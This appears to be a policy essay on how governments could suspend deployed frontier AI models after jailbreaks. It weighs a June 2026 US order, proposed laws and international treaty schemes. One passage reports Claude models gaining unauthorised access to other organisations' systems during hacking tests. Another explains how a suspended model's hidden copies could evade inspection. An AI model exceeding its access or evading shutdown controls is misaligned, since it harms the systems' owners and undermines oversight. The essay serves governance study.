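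The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) lists four violations that would let an agency act. Three are procedural, such as failing to publish a required risk report or denying the evaluator enough access. The fourth is a finding, by the company or its evaluator, that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards in place. The agency could impose fines, bar the company from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

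This would work better than the AI Kill Switch Act in the case of Egret, which completed 50% of its exercises after the jailbreak, because nobody would have to wait for an attack. It would probably leave the hosted version of Heron on sale, since Heron's classifiers still limited its score to 2%.

Anthropic also offers lawmakers several ways to limit the agency. One would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, and another would make it sue for any remedy. In an emergency, a provisional measure would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. If Congress had adopted these limits before June, officials could not have stopped Fable based on Amazon's call. They would have needed a finding from Anthropic or an independent evaluator, and would then have had to go to court. These limits protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they are risky if the evaluator is slow or too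 friendly with the company that hired it. Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators to developers at random in high-stakes cases, which would help with the second problem.

The plan has not become law. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance. The framework partly addresses that charge by exempting companies that earn at most $500 million a year from AI and spend at most $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company close to either threshold could still see the rules as a reason not to grow.

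### An "FDA for AI", or something worse?

Earlier in 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, called for an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* reports that the administration later retreated from the idea. The essay opposes such licensing but argues that the June order was worse. It notes that all software has vulnerabilities, and predicts that companies will delay new models if the government can stop one over a vulnerability without explaining why. This prediction is hard to check, since OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

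The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, developed the comparison with medicines. It opposes an FDA for AI because it thinks companies would capture the agency and politicians would use it against firms they disliked. But it argues that a regulator created by Congress has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasoning and allow appeals. In the Fable case, Anthropic had to negotiate privately, and the public learned about the jailbreak from news reports. Cato called the result "a licensing system in disguise" and urged Congress to set up a regime with clear limits.

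Cato is right that the June process lacked published reasons and a clear route of appeal. Its trust in formal procedure fits less well with its own complaint that the FDA can impose extra reviews for political reasons. A written standard doesn't prevent favouritism, but it does let a court check the decision against it. Formal procedure can also be very slow. Withdrawing Makena, for example, took 30 months.

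Supporters of a government role mostly accept the criticism of how officials acted in June. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, told Axios that the process felt "very ad hoc". Helen Toner wanted a technically capable agency that could work closely with companies, so that neither industry nor government had full control. CNAS argued that a standing process for assessing jailbreaks would give the government a reliable assessment of the danger while leaving the decisions to the government.

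A formal process can be fast, as aircraft groundings show, and it need not publish evidence that could help attackers. An authority can give the company the full evidence in confidence and publish a summary that omits the jailbreak itself. Speed is still the government's best defence of informal action, because officials may learn of a danger that no statute anticipated.

### Who would report a flaw?

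A recall power may discourage the people who know most about a model from reporting its faults. Suppose Heron's maker discovers a serious jailbreak and would lose $10 million for each day of suspension. If it reports the flaw, the authority suspends Heron for 30 days, which costs the company $300 million. A company that cared only about money would stay silent, because a 20% chance that somebody else reports the flaw and triggers the same suspension has an expected cost of $60 million.

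The authority could fine companies for concealment, but in this example the fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion before reporting became cheaper than silence. A better option is to be more lenient with companies that report early. If prompt reporting and a working repair limited the suspension to three days, reporting would cost $30 million, half the expected cost of silence. The authority should offer this only when the repair works, because reporting a problem doesn't make the model safer.

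A company can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Requiring outside tests makes this less tempting, as does protecting employees who report problems. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous internal reporting channels and forbid retaliation against people who report in good faith.

There is some evidence that companies will disclose embarrassing facts even when the government can act against them. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched records of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It published them on 30 July, a month after the Commerce Department lifted its order against Fable, and urged other companies to do similar searches. But both companies disclosed events that occurred during tests, so neither had much to fear for a product already on sale. By October the EU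 was investigating both, which may make the next company more cautious about disclosing.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. An authority that could order a suspension would give outside researchers more leverage, because a company could no longer set a finding aside just by disagreeing with it.

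Rivals have the opposite incentive, since a competitor's suspension may bring them customers. Their reports can still be accurate, and they have the skill to find flaws that others miss. The authority should accept these reports but require the rival to declare its interest, and should reproduce the finding itself before imposing anything longer than a brief stop. CNAS's plan to test each jailbreak on models across the industry would also help deter self-serving reports, because a company that reports a rival's flaw might have its own model suspended for the same one.

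### The parts of a complete procedure

None of the American examples covers everything that a company, its customers and the public would need to know:

| Part | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Officials' own assessment | One of four incidents outside testing | One of four violations |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
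| Reasons | Legal powers cited, evidence withheld | Report to Congress | Published evaluations |
| Time limit | None | None | Provisional measures may lapse |
| Appeal | A customer sued, but no court ruled | Reconsideration, then a federal court | Fast court review |
| Return | No test stated | No test stated | Correct the violation, for bans on new models |

A law could set two levels of evidence for suspending a model. A credible, specific report of severe danger would justify a suspension of up to three days. A longer suspension would require either that someone has reproduced the flaw and its severity rating is above a published level, or that a test score is above a published limit. An actual attack could also trigger a suspension, but the authority shouldn't have to wait for one.

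One named official should decide whether to suspend a model, and everyone should know where to send a warning. Axios reported that Amazon took its concerns about Fable to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already familiar with the Mythos models because large banks planned to use them. A less well-connected researcher could not have done that. The technical staff who reproduce the flaw should record their own conclusion so a court can later see whether the official followed it.

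The company should receive written reasons and the evidence when the suspension begins, or within hours if the danger is immediate. It can't repair a flaw it has only heard about in a telephone call. The public version of the reasons should state what kind of danger the authority found, which model it affects and when the order ends.

A short suspension should expire automatically unless the official renews it on stronger evidence. The company should be able to appeal at once to someone who did not make the original decision, while the model stays off. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, silence from the secretary counts as a refusal, so an overworked or reluctant department could keep a model off by doing nothing. If silence ended the suspension, the department would have an incentive to decide on time. A dangerous model could then return because an official missed a deadline, but a signed renewal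 with reasons would prevent that.

Finally, the order should specify a test for the model's return. For Heron, it might require a new classifier that blocks at least 99% of attempts with the reported technique. A handful of attempts can't confirm that, but if 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. They should also look for new variations, since a real attacker would. If Heron passes, it should go back on sale unless the authority objects within a few days on the basis of a new finding.

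## How could a suspension work across borders?

A company may build a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell access to it in a hundred others. The procedures discussed so far assume that one government has power over all three activities. No international body can currently order a frontier model off the market, so a government that finds a danger in a foreign model must persuade another government to act or block the model at home.

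### Four arrangements

An international agency could order a suspension itself, or it could certify states that regulate AI properly and withdraw the certificate of any state that lets a dangerous model stay in use. Under a host-state system, the country where the developer is based would decide, and other countries would recognise its decision. Finally, each state could decide for its own territory.

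| Arrangement | Who can start it | Who can veto it | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency orders the stop | Any member, or the agency's own testers | Members with a veto, probably the leading AI powers | Days, if they agree |
| An agency withdraws certification | The agency's auditors, or a member that complains | The agency's governing board | Months or years |
| The host state decides and others recognise it | Anyone who can convince the host state's regulator | The host state | Hours |
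| Each state blocks the model at home | That state's regulator | Nobody abroad | Hours to weeks |

The host state can act fastest because it has direct power over the company. The American order of June 2026 stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within hours, and no other government had to recognise it because Anthropic cut off all its users itself. Recognition matters when someone else controls a copy, such as a foreign hospital that runs the model on its own servers. But a host state that approved the model may be slow to admit a mistake, as the American regulator was with the Boeing 737 MAX.

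No other government can veto a national block, and one state's decision may prompt others to act. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from aviation. In 2015 the United Kingdom stopped all flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after a charter flight from there to St Petersburg crashed in the Sinai desert. Other countries could consider the British decision and make their own.

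A national block does little to stop attackers, because someone abroad can still use the model against a target inside the country. An international agency's order would apply in every member state, but governments would first have to give the agency that power. The best-known proposals for such agencies focus on setting standards and limiting training.

### What the proposals say about life after approval

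In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards and help states adopt them. It might also check compliance, by methods ranging from states' own reports to inspections of large data centres. States could refuse to import AI from countries the organisation had not certified. Ho and colleagues warned that international standard-setting tends to be slow, and suggested that the organisation might need to work with faster-moving groups of experts. Their description of the organisation does not mention suspending a model already in use.

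Trager and colleagues developed the certification idea in more detail, proposing an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or models. In one version of the scheme, a certified state would license large data centres, frontier models and the companies that train them, and its regulator would control access to models after release. If Heron's score rose from 20% to 45%, the host state's regulator would therefore decide whether to suspend it. The proposal sets no procedure or deadline for suspending an individual model.

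The agency's main sanction would be to withdraw the host state's certificate, after which other states would restrict trade in AI with it. This would put pressure on a negligent regulator, but it would also hurt every AI company in the country because of one model. The sanction would also be slow to work. Trager and colleagues based the agency partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering. They report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations took ten years to rise from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

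The proposal leaves open how the agency's board would vote. The options include weighted votes, permanent seats and decisions by consensus. Under a consensus rule, a state with a seat on the board could block the withdrawal of its own certificate.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, comes closest to providing for an agency that gives orders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let a technical body pause any training run that showed worrying abilities. In an emergency, the head of that body could change some of the treaty's limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each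 with a veto.

None of the treaty's 15 articles covers the suspension of an approved model. Article XIII lets the technical body test models that members have trained within the limits, and the commentary describes a case almost the same as Heron's, in which a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better. The results would help the body decide whether to change its limits, such as the amount of computing power allowed for training. Its head could also publish a warning, but nothing in the article would take Heron out of use.

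The treaty could stop a model indirectly. If inspectors cannot establish that a group of AI chips is doing only permitted work, the operator must switch the chips off, which stops every model running on them. This applies whether or not the models are dangerous.

Scher and colleagues focused on training because they wanted to prevent dangerous models from being built. They acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments will also have to control its use, and that this would require more invasive measures.

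The proposals of 2026 also deal largely with future models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China to limit the computing power used for training. Such a limit governs which models companies may build, so it would not take an existing one off the market. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside companies and coordinating checkpoints for new capabilities. Perez points out that these proposals leave open how to stop a system that is already running.

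Perez's plan would require operators to maintain a working way to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it. It would also let authorities give emergency orders to whoever runs the underlying infrastructure. A country with data centres but no AI developers could use that power against a foreign model.

### A model built in A, run in B and used in C

Suppose Heron's maker is based in state A and runs the model in data centres in state B. Hospitals in state C use it through the API to check prescriptions. C's government testers find that new agent software lets Heron attack the control systems of water plants. They have only a customer's access, so they cannot test Heron without its safeguards.

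C can block Heron within a day if its law allows. C's hospitals then lose the service, while its water plants remain exposed to anyone who uses Heron from another country. C needs help from A or B to remove that danger.

A has the most complete remedy, because its order to the company applies wherever the company runs the model. C sends its evidence to A's regulator, which takes, say, three days to reproduce the result. If the regulator is convinced, Heron goes offline everywhere on the fourth day, but C has nobody to appeal to if it isn't.

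B can order its data centres to stop running Heron if its law allows it. The order may work just as quickly, but the company can copy the weights to another country and resume service once it has rented enough chips there. B may not know that Heron is running on its territory until C tells it.

With a certification agency, C could complain that A's regulator was failing in its duties, but an audit would take months. Trager and colleagues propose licensing data centres, which might help sooner. Licensed data centres could not supply computing power to unlicensed projects, so B's data centres would probably have to drop Heron if A withdrew the model's licence, though that decision would still be up to A.

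An agency with the power to give orders could bind A's company and B's data centres at the same time. It would need about as long as A's regulator to reproduce the result, plus time for its members to decide. As a rough guide to the pace, the draft treaty's complaints procedure requires the accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But if A had a veto, C would be no better off than before.

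C also has to hand over a working method of attack, and every additional government that receives it could leak or use it. Trager and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, handles a similar problem when states share secret intelligence. States can brief its director general and a few staff privately, and the agency restricts who sees the material. An AI agency could likewise let a small team reproduce C's result and tell other member states only how serious it was.

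### Why A might refuse

By the earlier formula, stopping Heron is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above F / (F + L). Suppose, as before, that a 30-day suspension of a safe Heron would cost $300 million (F) and leaving a dangerous Heron in use would cost $3 billion (L). A earns most of the revenue, but most of the potential victims live elsewhere:

| | Loss if a safe Heron is stopped (F) | Loss if a dangerous Heron stays in use (L) | Stopping is worthwhile above |
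|---|---|---|---|
| State A | $210 million | $150 million | 58% |
| State B | $30 million | $150 million | 17% |
| State C | $30 million | $900 million | 3% |
| Other states | $30 million | $1.8 billion | 2% |
| World | $300 million | $3 billion | 9% |

In the earlier example, reproducing a reported flaw raised the probability of danger to 33%. At that level, a suspension would benefit B, C and the world as a whole, but it would not benefit A if A counted only its own losses. A's officials could conclude this without being corrupt or careless, because most of the damage would happen in other countries.

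The threat of trade restrictions could change A's decision. At 33%, A expects to lose $140 million by stopping Heron and $50 million by leaving it in use. If refusing also cost A more than $90 million in foreign sales, stopping would be cheaper. Losing its certificate would cost a country with a large AI industry far more than that. But the threat is credible only if other states would carry it out, and some of them depend on A's models. Trager and colleagues suggest, as one option, certifying only states that have written the trade restrictions into their own law.

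C may depend too heavily on Heron to suspend it. If its hospitals have no fallback, a 30-day suspension might cost C $600 million instead of $30 million. Stopping would then be worthwhile for C only above 40%, so at 33% C would prefer to keep the model that its own testers had found dangerous. The threshold for the whole world would rise too, but only to 22%. Ho and colleagues also considered an international partnership that would develop or acquire advanced AI and share access to it. Such a partnership could keep a fallback model ready for countries in C's position.

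A rival state with AI companies of its own has the opposite bias. If suspending Heron would bring those companies $50 million in new sales, the rival gains even if Heron is safe. Giving A a veto would protect it from a false accusation but also let it ignore a true one. It would be better to have testers from a country with no competing product reproduce the finding, and to let A argue its case but not vote on it. However, Trager and colleagues warn that powerful states may refuse to join an agency in which they have too little influence.

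### How allies reacted in June 2026

The American order of June 2026 cut off foreign governments as well as companies. Many allies were already relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems, according to Just Security. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate and former interior minister, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Within two days, the news agency AFP reported "a wave of criticism" (*US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*, Digital Journal, 2026).

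Retailleau made the remark while campaigning, not in government, so it is weak evidence of what France would do. But policymakers in Canada and Europe were already trying to reduce their reliance on American technology, and the order gave them another reason. Just Security also pointed out a double standard: the US government made Anthropic cut off allied governments a week after President Trump's memorandum sought to protect American forces from being cut off in the same way.

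Allies that fear another sudden cut-off can look for other suppliers. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. Some allies may choose open-weight models, which nobody can recall. A host state that suspends models without warning could therefore end up with fewer countries using models it can suspend. Allies would have less reason to switch if the host state notified their governments privately and, where safe, let them keep using the models for defensive work.

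### Checking that the model is really off

Anyone with an account can check that a public service has stopped. In the three-state example, C's testers would send Heron a request and get an error message. They could also check whether the company was offering the same model under a new name by comparing that model's answers to unusual prompts with answers they had saved from Heron. Continued use inside the company is much harder to detect.

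Scher and colleagues describe a detailed system for checking what AI chips are doing, designed mainly to enforce limits on training. Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared data centre. Inspectors could monitor the chips with cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators might also have to declare what work the chips had done, and inspectors could rerun some of it to check whether the results matched.

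Rerunning past work looks like the most useful way to check that a suspended model is not in use. Suppose a data centre operator in B declares that a cluster ran only last year's model. Inspectors choose a sample of past requests, run them on last year's model and compare the answers with the recorded ones. If Heron had produced the recorded answers, many of them would not match. The operator could leave Heron's work out of the declaration, so inspectors would also have to check that the declared work accounted for all the time and power the chips had used.

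Some of the other methods work better for training than for running a finished model. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so inspectors can prevent it by limiting those connections. Such limits cannot distinguish Heron from a permitted model, because both can run on slow connections. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

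The 16-chip limit has a similar weakness. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the amount of training that the treaty bans, so the limit is a serious obstacle to training. But together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model, which takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A small team could therefore run a very large suspended model on chips outside routine inspection. The team could not serve millions of customers, but it might not need to if it wanted the model for hacking.

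Under the draft treaty, a member could also request an inspection of a suspected site. The United States and China would both have to approve it, and the country concerned would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. An operator would struggle to remove thousands of chips unnoticed in that time, but could stop a model and delete its weights within minutes. Employees are a better source of information about secret use, and the treaty would protect those who report violations and offer them asylum. Chips that securely report their own activity could eventually replace some inspections, but Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the technology might take another two to five years.

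Military use is especially hard to check. Trager and colleagues exclude it from their scheme. Scher and colleagues would include military data centres, but might give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks. State A could therefore stop Heron for C's hospitals while its own armed forces kept using it. Outsiders may not know which rules apply to that use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security partly because governments often do not publish the relevant rules, so researchers cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

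No inspection can prove that every copy of the weights is gone. Inspectors can watch a company delete the copies it declares, but a backup fits on a few drives and uses no power in storage. An international order could realistically require proof that the public service is off and that no declared civilian data centre is running the model on a large scale. Other countries would have to take country A's word on whether its armed forces are using the model and whether any hidden copies exist.
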